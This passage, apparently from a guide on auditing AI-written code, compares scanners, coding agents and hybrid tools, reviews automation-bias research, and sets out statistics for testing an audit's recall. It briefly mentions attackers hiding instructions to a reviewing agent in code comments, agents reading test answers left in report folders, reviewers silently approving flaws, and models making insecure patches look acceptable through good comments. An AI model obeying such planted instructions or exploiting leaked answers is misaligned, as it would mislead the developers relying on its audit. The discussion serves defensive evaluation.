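These tools miss the overflow because the line `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` is dangerous only when *n* is large enough for the multiplication to overflow. A tool that matches patterns would have to flag every such line, including the many safe ones. A tool that follows data through a program looks for a path from an attacker's input to the dangerous line, and an isolated function may not contain the start of that path. Z3 doesn't need such a path because Blain and Noiseux let *n* take any value, so it is partly reasonable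 that the analysers don't report the overflow.

The comparison also favours COBALT, the researchers' own tool, because it selected the 90 flaws. But a team with C or C++ code shouldn't take a clean result from an ordinary scanner as evidence that its memory arithmetic is safe. Blain and Noiseux recommend compiling such code with options that stop the program when it misuses memory. These options only expose a flaw if a test supplies a value that triggers it, so the tests should include extremely large numbers.

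Static analysers also overlook absent protections, such as the missing login limits in the test by Ong and Vikati. In the same study, Claude Code usually relied on outside security packages, while Codex more often built protections from the language's built-in functions. A package scanner therefore has more to check in Claude's applications, and Codex's custom security code needs closer reading.

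An analyser's main advantage is that it applies the same rules to every file and gives the same answer each time. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri still regard static analysers as a critical check before code is merged, although these tools miss flaws that depend on who should have access or on how services interact. An agent can sort the analyser's alerts into real and false ones, and *SastBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this task. It uses publicly recorded vulnerabilities as real alerts and other analyser findings as false ones. The false labels are only approximate, so an agent that recognises a real flaw among the supposed false alerts would lose points. Sorting also can't recover a flaw for which the analyser raised no alert.

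### Attacking the running application

*AI code review has come a long way*, by Chaddha and Cao, compared four tools on three web applications that Codex, Claude Code and Cursor had written: a patient portal, a bank and an insurance system. Chaddha and Cao work for ProjectDiscovery, which sells one of the tools, Neo. It reads the code and then attacks a running copy of the application. Neo used Claude Opus 4.6, as did Claude Code, which read the code without running it. The researchers reviewed 115 distinct findings by hand and confirmed 74 vulnerabilities, 21 of them critical or high in severity.

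| Tool | Method | Real findings | False positives | Critical or high, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo | Agent that reads code and attacks the application | 66 | 5 | 21 |
| Claude Code | Agent that reads code | 41 | 24 | 13 |
| Invicti | Conventional scanner of the running application | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Snyk | Static analyser | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Two examples in Chaddha and Cao's *Inside the benchmark* show where running the application helps. In the insurance system, a user could keep working in an open session after an administrator had deactivated their account. Neo tested this by logging in as the user, deactivating the account as an administrator, and then repeating the user's requests. In the other example, the database library returned every column of a user's record by default, including the password hash (a scrambled form of the password). No line of the application's code requested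 the hash, but it was easy to see in the server's reply.

Testing a running application can also disprove a finding. Claude Code reported that bank customers could make themselves administrators by adding a role to a profile update. The function copied every field it received into the user's record, but a definition in another file let only five harmless fields reach it. When Neo sent a request with a new first name and the role "admin", only the name changed.

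The results don't prove that running the application caused all of Neo's lead. In the bank application, Neo found that the refund route added any requested amount to an account, even if the original payment was much smaller. It first detected the missing check by reading the code, which Claude Code could have done too, and then confirmed it with a refund of almost a million dollars. Neo also had a longer prompt and repeated its search, and a deep run like this one takes several hours. Claude Code ran /security-review, which is meant for a single change and excludes many kinds of finding, and then received two more prompts.

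Neo also had more chances to find flaws. Its 66 findings include four from follow-up testing after ProjectDiscovery published the first results. Without those four, Neo's count is 62 of 70, and Claude Code's share rises from 55% to 59%. The total includes only flaws that these tools found, so a flaw that all four missed doesn't lower any tool's score. The conventional tools' poor results come from only three applications and may not hold elsewhere.

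Neo missed eight confirmed problems, including that the bank had no account lockout and kept no audit records of privileged actions. Claude Code found both by reading the code. Chaddha and Cao had told Neo to concentrate on serious flaws, which may explain the misses. Testing the running invoice application is the best way to learn whether a stranger can open an invoice, but reading the code shows more directly that a change to the payout account leaves no record.

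### Rules that tell a model where to look

A hybrid tool uses a conventional program to list every place an attacker might reach, then has a model judge each one. In the invoice application, the program would list all the routes, and the model would have to answer the ownership question for `get_invoice` even if it would never have opened that file on its own.

Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) compares one such tool, Semgrep Multimodal, with models that search for vulnerabilities by themselves. The test uses open-source projects whose vulnerabilities Semgrep's researchers had already identified.

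| Method | Precision | Recall | Cost per real finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Multimodal with Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with a detailed prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
| Claude Security with Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 |
| GPT-5.5 with a detailed prompt | 68.8% | 9.2% | $0.68 |

Precision is similar for all four methods, so the main difference is how many flaws each found. Semgrep attributes this difference to coverage, since models working alone can overlook up to 90% of a program's endpoints. For every 100 real vulnerabilities, Opus with a prompt would find about 13 for $10, Semgrep Multimodal about 44 for $27, and Claude Security 12 for almost $900. Semgrep Multimodal, the hybrid, costs less per finding than Opus but more in total because it finds more.

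Semgrep sells the winning tool and chose the projects, the known vulnerabilities and the competing prompt. Its advantage was seven- to eightfold until it improved that prompt, which roughly doubled the models' recall. Even the hybrid missed more than half of the known vulnerabilities. A user can copy part of the method by making an agent list every route first, but a conventional program produces that list more reliably, because an agent may leave out a route without noticing.

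Other vendors' tests gave Codex and Claude Code very different results, so the absolute scores mean little. DeepSource, which sells a hybrid tool, ranks its own product first on 165 real vulnerabilities with an F1 of 84.5%, ahead of Codex at 77.7% and Claude Code at 62.4%. Even with perfect precision, Codex's F1 requires a recall of at least 64%. But Moya, in *Fluid Attacks' AI SAST outperformed coding agents in our vulnerability benchmark*, reports that Codex and Claude Code each missed about nine in ten of 100 real vulnerabilities, while the best version of Fluid Attacks' own product caught 72%. Differences in code, prompts and model versions could all contribute to the gap. Each vendor's product won its own test, so a buyer learns more by running the candidates on code with known flaws.

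### Which combination suits which OWASP category

None of these experiments compares combinations of tools across all ten OWASP categories, so the choices below are judgements based on how each tool works and on the failures described above. "Agent" means a strong model in a fresh context, preferably a different model from the one that wrote the code.

| OWASP 2025 category | Suitable combination | Reason |
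|---|---|---|
| A01 Broken Access Control | A program that lists every route, an agent that judges each one, and requests from accounts with different roles | The list prevents skipped routes, and the requests show who can really read or change a record |
| A02 Security Misconfiguration | A configuration scanner and a scanner of the running application | Settings on the server can override those in the repository |
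| A03 Software Supply Chain Failures | A package scanner, then an agent | The scanner has a current list of vulnerable versions, and the agent can check whether the application uses the vulnerable part |
| A04 Cryptographic Failures | A static analyser and an agent | A rule can find a weak algorithm, but whether it matters depends on what the algorithm protects |
| A05 Injection | A static analyser that traces input, an agent that judges the path, and a harmless test attack | Models can lose track of data across many files, while an analyser may not recognise a custom protection |
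| A06 Insecure Design | Two different models working from the threat model, then tests of complete workflows | No general rule says that a refund can't exceed the payment |
| A07 Authentication Failures | An agent and tests that follow a sequence of events | A session may stay open after an administrator deactivates the account |
| A08 Software or Data Integrity Failures | A static analyser for unsafe data loading, an agent for missing signature checks, and a forged message | A missing check has no line for a rule to match, but the application's response to a forgery reveals it |
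| A09 Security Logging & Alerting Failures | An agent, then a trial alarm that staff must notice | The code shows whether the program records an event, but not whether anyone responds |
| A10 Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions | An agent that reads the error handling, and tests that make the database or login service fail | Ordinary use may never reach the code that runs after a failure |

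## How people read the report, and automation bias

A person usually reads the findings and decides what to fix and whether to release the code. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong alert, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because no alert came.

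Suppose an audit agent wrongly reports that strangers can open the PDFs in the invoice application. A developer who believes the report and adds another restriction makes an error of commission, and may lock clients out of their own invoices. If the agent instead overlooks the forged payment and the developer releases the application without opening the payment route's file, the developer makes an error of omission. This error is harder to catch because, unlike a needless fix, it leaves no changed lines to test or for a colleague to review.

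*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an ethics article, distinguishes a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, a user follows the system without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach, as when a developer never opens the payment route. In the strong form, the user knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway. For example, a developer might notice that the route checks no signature but assume that the agent would have reported a real problem. Making people open the file therefore helps only with the weak form.

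### Why people stop checking

Most research on automation bias comes from aviation, industrial control and medicine. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that people neglect to monitor a system when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and novices do this, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. They also found that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A senior engineer who reads an audit report between other tasks is therefore also at risk.

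*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) summarises earlier reviews which found that users trust a more accurate system more and so examine its output less. Undue trust also becomes more likely when the output is hard to verify. Both conditions can apply to an audit. If an agent's last twenty findings were all real, few developers will question the twenty-first. Confirming that a route is safe may also mean tracing a request through several files.

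Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of error in an experiment where 120 medical students each prescribed for nine invented patients. Every case included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. In three cases, the prescribing software warned about the dangerous medicine. In another three, it warned about a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one. In the rest, the students knew that the software wasn't checking. They had a drug reference throughout, and the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and to always double-check.

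| Alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine | Left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped the students a great deal, but when the software missed the danger, the students did much worse than they had with no alerts. Interruptions and longer cases made no significant difference to the bias, although the reviews name workload as a cause. Heavy workload may increase automation bias, but having uninterrupted time to read the report doesn't remove it.

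We can use the table to estimate roughly how much an imperfect tool must catch to be worth having. If the software catches a share *r* of the dangerous medicines, the students miss 8.3*r* + 77.8(1 − *r*) percent of them. This equals the 49.1% they miss without alerts when *r* is about 0.41. If *r* is higher, the students miss fewer dangerous medicines overall, even though they miss more of those the software fails to flag than they would without it. The 41% figure applies only to these students and alerts, and people might trust a tool differently if it failed more or less often. An audit can involve the same trade-off, with the reader catching more flaws overall but fewer of those the agent missed.

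### Experiments with developers

None of the experiments on code discussed here had people read a security audit. The closest involve general code reviews and security patches.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) collected 72 reviews by 29 developers with industrial experience. The researchers had planted 48 issues, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic bugs, in small Java and Python programs. The developers did a third of the reviews without help, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a complete list of the planted issues, which the researchers had written but presented as AI-written.

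| Measure | No automated review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that the reviews covered between them | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

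GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. The developers kept most of its comments but added few of the planted issues it had missed, so they ended up no better at finding them than developers working alone. The extra issues in their reviews were mostly minor. The differences in time and confidence weren't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI review slowed anyone down. There was also no sign that it saved time, even when the list was complete and correct, perhaps because the developers still had to read and check each comment. Developers' impressions can be more favourable. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports that four of nine developers said an AI reviewer had saved them time, but it doesn't report any measured times.

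A typical review covered about as much code with GPT-4's help as without it, but the reviewers who had that help concentrated on the places GPT-4 had pointed out, so together they covered 23% fewer lines. This matters for any team that relies on a second reader, because two colleagues who start from the same audit report may likewise leave the same files unread.

The experiment used GPT-4, which is now an old model, and programs of at most 528 lines, with only 24 reviews per condition. A current agent would probably list more of the planted issues, which would improve the developers' reviews. But the strongest models still missed about a quarter of the flaws in SecPRBench, and this experiment gives little reason to expect readers who start from the agent's findings to find the rest.

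A more recent experiment, this one on security, found distrust of AI. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone and colleagues analysed choices by 79 master's students and 14 professionals. For each of four real vulnerabilities, participants chose between two patches. The researchers then told them that a person had written one patch and a language model the other, and let them choose again. Language models had actually written both. Participants abandoned their first choice in 32 of 186 cases (17%) when told a model had written it, and in 12 of 186 (6%) when told a person had.

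The professionals showed no such difference, with two switches out of 28 under each label. They also gave security as a reason for their choice less often, in 27% of their answers compared with 49% of the students'. Everyone knew that both patches were "plausible", meaning that they compiled and passed the relevant tests. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took this as a sign that the security was sound and focused on other qualities, but this is a guess based on only 14 professionals. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone chose the better patch. Of all the participants, 86% said that readability influenced them and 82% said that the comments in the patch did, so a model could make its patches more acceptable by commenting them well, without making them any safer.

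*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) restates the 2023 finding by Perry and colleagues about overtrust among developers who write code with an AI assistant. Its own study of 15 engineers, based on interviews and observation, is too small and too different in design to replicate that finding. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that developers who delegate their coding may gradually lose the skills needed to judge the code, but finds limited evidence on how prolonged AI use affects experienced engineers' ability to audit security-critical code.

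### How an audit report invites these errors

A developer may think the label "VERIFIED" in a /cso report means that an attack succeeded, when the agent may only have read the code. That developer has no reason to test the finding and may confidently "fix" a false positive. These experiments did not test such labels in an audit, but the professionals' possible reaction to "plausible" suggests how readers could accept a label for a limited check in place of a fuller check. It is safer to describe the check itself, for example "traced in the code, not attacked" or "a stranger's account received invoice 1042 on the test server".

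A confidence score of 8 out of 10 also looks more exact than it is. *Leveling Up Secure Code Reviews with Claude Code* (Luke, 2026) instead uses three levels based on evidence. "High" requires direct evidence in the code, "medium" means the conclusion is likely but depends on code the agent hasn't seen, and "low" means the agent is speculating because it lacks context. The model can still assign the wrong level, but a reader can check it, for example by looking for the line of code that a "high" finding should cite.

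An empty findings list is the easiest part of a report to misread, because an agent that found every protection in place and an agent that never looked can produce the same blank page. The report should show which of these happened:

| What happened in the invoice audit | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| The agent found the ownership check on every invoice route | The list of routes, with the line that protects each one |
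| The filter removed two suspected flaws | One line about each, with the reason |
| The diff was empty | "No code reviewed" |
| The chosen scope skipped webhooks | "Payment messages not checked" |
| The model's safeguards stopped the search | "Access control check incomplete" |

The order of a report can also affect what its reader notices. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants reviewed code with the files in different orders. Participants were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. If this carries over to audits, readers of an alphabetical list of routes would pay more attention to `/about` than to `/webhooks/payment`, so it would be better to sort the list by threat-model ranking.

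A reader can also approve a mistake before the main audit begins. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which agents prepare material for people to check, and names automation bias as a threat to those checks. In one example, an agent links a small interface change to an unrelated issue, and the developer approves the link without reading it. Later agents then summarise the change in the wrong context and assign reviewers with the wrong expertise. An audit that asks its user to confirm an inferred threat model has the same weakness. If the user clicks "yes" to the statement that a gateway limits logins, every later step will rely on that statement.

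### The dispute over human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. It relies on existing research, starting with the weaknesses of human reviewers. One study at Microsoft concluded that reviewers don't catch deep logic errors, and another found that their comments are mostly about style, small improvements and the author's intentions. Reviewing takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and a change can wait more than a day for a response.

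Monperrus expects AI-written code to make this worse. Agents produce plausible code faster than people can read it, so the queue grows, and reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. The company then has an approval on record but little assurance. A reviewing agent can read the whole file, its history and its tests at any hour, and can try a fix. Monperrus therefore proposes that an independent agent review each change and that a person step in only when the agent reports uncertainty or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

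The paper also concedes that a person who is unsure will usually say so, whereas a model may silently approve, and that the reviewing model may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code. It acknowledges that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewer in a comment or a variable name, which no known defence fully prevents, and that no named person is accountable if an automated approval causes harm. Monperrus therefore keeps human review for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has received.

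The plan's main weakness is the rule for calling in a person, because an agent that misses a flaw and approves the code doesn't report uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.7's empty reports in the Airbnb test were concentrated on small changes, which a risk threshold could easily let through too. Monperrus suggests requiring several different agents to agree, which should help, but SecPRBench includes flaws that no model found.

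Some of the evidence for replacing reviewers is also weaker than Monperrus suggests. The paper cites high scores on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs that somebody has already reported, but a security reviewer has to find unreported ones. It cites a study of penetration testing to support its claim that AI scanners outperform many manual reviewers, but penetration testers attack systems instead of reviewing code changes. It also calls agent reviews deterministic, although Semgrep got different findings from identical runs.

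The criticism of routine human approval is stronger. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study added little to what GPT-4 had already found, so a person's signature at the end of an audit is worth little unless they have done something the agent didn't. Monperrus's own exceptions would also cover much of the invoice application's audit. The agent may never have been told whether a client may forward an invoice to an accountant, for example, and a person has to answer that question.

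Luke, who works at the security company SpecterOps, has the agent explain how an application works, then decides whether it is vulnerable. Asking the agent for vulnerabilities had produced a long list of findings, mostly false positives. In one example, Luke examined BloodHound, a program that maps how an attacker could move through an organisation's accounts. Users search it with queries in a language called Cypher. Luke showed the agent one such query and asked for its path through the code. The agent traced it to a filter that blocks forbidden operations before the query reaches the database, quoting each function along the way. Luke then knew to look for operations that the filter failed to block.

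Luke caught a mistake in the agent's summary, which named Neo4j as the database that handles these queries, when BloodHound uses PostgreSQL for them. The description of the application that Luke had given the agent mentioned a Neo4j database, so the agent may have repeated it. A reader could easily take that kind of agreement between the description and the summary as confirmation.

Luke reports experience but no measurements, and the method requires someone with Luke's expertise. Romeo and Conti warn that very technical explanations can increase misplaced trust among less experienced people. Still, an explanation is easier to check than a bare verdict, because a reader can compare each step with the quoted code. The method also doesn't produce an empty findings list, which someone could mistake for approval.

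### Countermeasures and their evidence

Tufano and colleagues recommend reading the code before the automated review. They expect this to reveal more issues but save no time, though they didn't test it. Developers may also dislike working in this order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar that compared an AI review shown at the start with an assistant that answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the AI review at the start, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

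A short first look may be an acceptable compromise. Before opening the report on the invoice application, the reader could take the two highest-ranked threats from the threat model, open the payment and invoice routes, and write a sentence about what protects each. If the reader writes "I see no signature check" for the payment route and the report has nothing on that route, there is a specific disagreement to resolve. A written note should also make it harder to dismiss the observation just because the agent didn't report the same thing.

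Some evidence from medicine indirectly supports listing what the agent did not check. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, students missed far fewer dangerous medicines when they knew the software wasn't checking than when it checked and failed. Knowing this apparently led many of them to check for themselves. The comparison is imperfect because the failing software also showed a false alert that may have distracted them. A line in an audit report is also easier to overlook than a system that is switched off, so the list should appear above the findings and use the application's own terms. For example, "Nobody has tried to forge a payment message" is more informative to a developer than "dynamic testing out of scope".

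Requiring a reason for each dismissal gives limited protection against automation bias. The students had to give a reason to override an alert, but they still obeyed most of the false ones. Only people who disagree with the software have to do extra work, so the rule may even encourage them to comply. Lyell and colleagues had no group without the rule, so its effect is unknown. In an audit, it could at least stop a reader worn down by false positives from deleting a real finding unread. A more balanced rule would require reviewers to cite the line that blocks the attack when they dismiss a finding, and to provide a test that carries out the attack when they accept one.

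Warnings and explanations are easy to add to a report, but the evidence that they help is mixed at best. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* identifies interface warnings as the most common remedy for overtrust in AI coding tools. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations often fail to improve decisions, but that making people put more effort into verification reduces complacency. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. A long explanation of why a finding is real therefore can't replace a test the reader can run.

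Assigning responsibility looks more promising. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, summarises flight simulator experiments in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In another simulator experiment, participants who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion if instructions can reduce the bias without preventing it. Crews in that experiment were as prone to the bias as people working alone. A team should therefore make one person responsible for the release decision, and should not count a second signature on the same report as an independent check. A second person, if available, can examine the riskiest routes without seeing the report.

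A team can also test its readers by planting a known flaw in a disposable copy of the application after the agent has finished, so that the report can't mention it. Or it can remove one confirmed finding from the report and see whether the reader discovers the flaw. Planted flaws reveal what people overlook. In a study by Tufano and colleagues, when developers had no complete list to start from, they found every planted issue in only 12 of 48 reviews. It is less clear whether these tests make people more careful afterwards. Romeo and Conti note that a system's failures, especially the first, can sharply reduce trust in it, so showing readers a flaw that the agent missed may work better than telling them that agents miss flaws.

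## Testing an audit before relying on it

A team can estimate the agent's recall by planting a few dozen flaws before the audit. Planting a flaw afterward tests the people who read the report instead. Published figures can't replace the team's own estimate, because they come from other code and prompts. The team should test the whole procedure it plans to use, including the exclusion list, the confidence gate and any verifiers, since each can remove a real finding.

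### Building the cases

A company with years of security tickets can build test cases from the code just before each fix, as Airbnb did. A new AI-written application has no history of fixes, so someone has to plant the flaws. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri suggest that engineers write insecure pull requests against the real codebase and never merge them. The team then knows which change introduced each flaw and can undo that change to get the repaired version. Planting flaws also lets the team choose the mix, whereas Airbnb's tickets contained so many authorisation flaws that the researchers had to sample them separately.

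Each vulnerable case needs a safe counterpart, or an agent that flags everything will get a perfect score. The most useful counterparts look suspicious without being vulnerable. For the invoice application, the pairs could be:

| Vulnerable version | Safe version |
|---|---|
| The invoice route doesn't check who may read the invoice | The route calls a shared function that makes the check |
| The API marks an invoice as paid before it checks the provider's signature | A function that runs before every webhook route checks the signature |
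| The API opens a PDF under whatever name the user sends | The API accepts the name only if it is in the list of that user's files |
| Nothing limits failed logins | The gateway's settings, which are in the repository, limit them |
| A change to the payout account leaves no record | The database records each change automatically |

/security-review and /cso exclude the last two flaws by default, so both will miss them. A team that cares about these flaws should count them as misses.

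At least one test case should omit the ownership check from every route, so that the agent can't find the flaw by comparing one route with another.

The number of flaws in each copy can also affect the result. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws in C files with one each, but 62% in files with three. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 91% with one flaw per file to 39% with nine. *MultiVulnBench* reports a similar drop on 20,000 files. The two models are old, and an agent with tools may search for longer. Still, a test with one flaw per copy could overstate how much the audit would find in an application with ten, so a few copies should contain several flaws.

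### Hiding the answers and scoring the reports

The agent can learn what the flaw is from a branch called `remove-owner-check`, a ticket number, or a later commit that restores the missing line. The tester should therefore give it a fresh copy with neutral names and without the original project history. /cso needs some history for phase 2, where it looks for leaked passwords, so the tester should create a short one that doesn't reveal the flaw. The *cso* prompt also tells the agent to compare its results with earlier reports in `.gstack/security-reports`. If that folder contains a report on a previous test, the agent can read the answers there.

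The team also needs to keep some cases away from whoever improves the prompt, because the prompt may otherwise come to fit the particular flaws it was tuned on. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri set no cases aside, so they allowed themselves only one round of changes. They recommend using repository reviews for quick experiments and saving change reviews to measure how well the agent catches flaws before a merge. A small team could tune its prompt on 20 cases, then test it once on another 20 at the end.

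Before the first run, the team should write down what counts as finding each flaw. For the invoice route, the report might have to name `get_invoice` and explain that a logged-in user can read other people's invoices. Searching reports for keywords is faster but less reliable, because a search for "authorisation" would also match a report about the wrong route. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) used keyword searches because its coding agents had produced so many reports on web plugins with known flaws. It also reran the analysis whenever an agent produced no report. Other testers should do the same, because a crashed run would otherwise count as missing the flaw in vulnerable code and as correctly finding nothing in safe code.

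A language model can do the scoring if a person also scores a sample of the results it marked "found" and a sample of those it marked "missed", without seeing its verdicts. Suppose 40 cases run three times give 120 verdicts, of which 63 are "found". The person scores 20 of each kind and disagrees with one "found" and five "missed". The corrected number of hits is 63 × 0.95 + 57 × 0.25, or about 74, which raises measured recall from 52.5% to 62%. A sample this small gives only a rough correction, but it shows that the model is too strict.

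### How many cases are enough

For a recall of *p* measured on *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

In the Airbnb test, GPT-5.5 found 21 of 40 flaws, or 52.5%. The formula gives a margin of 15.5 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 37% to 68%. The more accurate method that Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri used gives 37.5% to 67.1%. A team would need about 1.96² × 0.25/0.05² = 384 cases to reduce the margin to five points, or 96 cases for a margin of ten points.

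Few teams will build 384 cases, but a small test can still rule out a bad audit. An agent that finds 7 of 10 flaws has a recall between about 40% and 89%. One that finds all 20 of 20 could still have a recall of only 86%. Running the same 40 cases three times shows how much the agent's results vary, but it isn't equivalent to running 120 cases because the repeats add no new kinds of flaw. These ranges also don't account for differences between the planted flaws and the ones the coding agent really makes.

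When a team compares two prompts on the same cases, only the cases where their results differ help show which is better. Suppose that, in a test of 40 cases, the new prompt finds five flaws the old one missed and misses one the old one found. The new prompt is ahead by four cases, or ten percentage points. But if the two were equally good, each of the six differences would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen 22% of the time. A six-to-none split in either direction would happen 3% of the time.

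The more prompts you test, the more likely it is that the best one scored well by luck. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) tested eight setups with each of four models, giving 32 results to choose from. The researchers therefore averaged two runs and chose their main comparison in advance.

### What a clean report means

Recall and the rate of false alarms together determine how much a clean report should reassure anyone. Suppose 10% of code changes are vulnerable, the agent raises an alarm on half of those, and it also raises one on 10% of safe changes. For 1,000 changes, the results are:

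| | Alarm | No findings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 860 changes with no findings, 50 (5.8%) are vulnerable. A clean report therefore lowers the risk that a change is vulnerable from 10% to 5.8%, a much smaller reduction than most people would assume. With a recall of 90%, the remaining risk would be 1.2%.

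Reducing false alarms barely lowers the risk that remains after a clean report. If the agent flagged only 1% of safe changes, that risk would still be 5.3%. A stricter confidence gate could even increase it, because the gate also lowers recall.

The 10% is an assumption, and a team should try other values, because a change to the login code is more likely to be vulnerable than a change to the help page. If the initial risk is 20%, a clean report lowers it to 12%, and if it is 2%, a clean report lowers it to about 1%.

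The table also shows why precision measured in a test can mislead. In a test with 40 vulnerable and 40 safe cases, the same agent would raise 20 correct alarms and four false ones, for a precision of 83%. In daily use, where one change in ten is vulnerable, 50 of its 140 alarms would be correct, for a precision of 36%.

### What repeated runs add

If each run has an independent 50% chance of finding each flaw, three runs will find 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the flaws on average. *Context Engineering* (2026) relies on this kind of reasoning when it suggests that two or three structured passes catch nearly all defects. But if an agent finds the same half of the flaws every time, the total stays at 50% however often it runs.

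A team can tell whether repeated runs miss different flaws or the same ones by counting how many runs found each flaw. If there are 40 known flaws and each of three independent runs has a 50% chance of finding each one, about five flaws should turn up in no run, 15 in one, 15 in two and five in all three. If 20 turn up in every run and 20 in none, more runs would waste money, and the team needs a different model, prompt or tool.

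An agent can report different findings each time it scans the same code. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python library for images, with GPT-5 mini. Each scan produced 125 to 147 findings, for a total of 243 distinct findings. Of these, 56 appeared in all ten scans and 55 appeared in only one. On average, three scans recovered 75.8% of the total and five recovered 85.7%. If every finding had been equally likely to appear in each scan, three scans would have recovered about 90%.

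These findings were not confirmed as vulnerabilities, so some of those the extra scans added may be false. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* counted only validated vulnerabilities. In that study, a single run found on average 68% to 91% of the vulnerabilities that two runs found together, depending on the model.

A team should report recall for the way it will use the agent. If it plans to run the audit once before each release, it should report the average recall of a single run. If it will always combine three runs, it can report their combined recall, along with their combined false alarms.

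### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

A real application has no complete list of its vulnerabilities to check an audit against. Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, estimates how many animals live in an area from the share of the second catch that had also been caught the first time. Since 1992, researchers have used it to estimate how many bugs remain after a software inspection.

Suppose two reviewers find 12 and 10 real bugs, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12 bugs, which suggests a recall of 50%. If so, the second reviewer's 10 bugs are half of the total:

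12 × 10/6 = 20 bugs.

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different bugs, so an estimated four remain unseen. Chapman's formula, which corrects for small numbers, gives a total of (13 × 11)/7 − 1, or about 19 bugs.

The calculation assumes that the two reviewers' chances of finding a bug are independent. If the application has ten more bugs that neither can recognise, the three counts stay the same and the estimate is still 20, although the true number is 30. In Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, one review each by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 left 65 undetected. The formula gives 56 × 64/35, or about 102 errors in total, of which only 17 would be undetected.

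The same problem occurs with human reviewers. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, found that software work doesn't fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, so the method underestimates the number of remaining bugs. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concluded that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, reports that most evaluations recommend a version that allows some bugs to be easier to find than others. That version still can't count bugs that no reviewer is able to see.

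A second source of a different kind may help. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied the method to incomplete activity logs. With two logs that failed together, the interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record raised this to 269. An audit could similarly pair an agent with a penetration tester instead of a second agent. However, if the agent looks mostly for injection flaws and the tester mostly for access control flaws, they will have few findings in common and the estimate will be too high. False positives that only one of them reports also raise the estimate, so the team should verify the findings first.

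With two similar agents, the estimate of unseen bugs is best read as a rough minimum, so a low estimate is weak evidence that the application is safe. A high estimate is still a good reason to keep looking.

### Public benchmarks and published evaluations

A team that can't build its own cases may turn to a public benchmark, but many of them measure how securely a model writes code and not how well it reviews code:

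| What the model or agent must do | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Write or complete code without introducing flaws | CyberSecEval, CWEval, SecRepoBench, SecureVibeBench and Veracode's tests |
| Find flaws in existing code | BigVul, PrimeVul, MultiVulnBench, SecPRBench and *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* |
| Sort a static analyser's alerts into real and false | SastBench |
| Carry out an attack | CVE-Bench and AnonVul |
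| Find, exploit and repair flaws, with a separate score for each | BountyBench |

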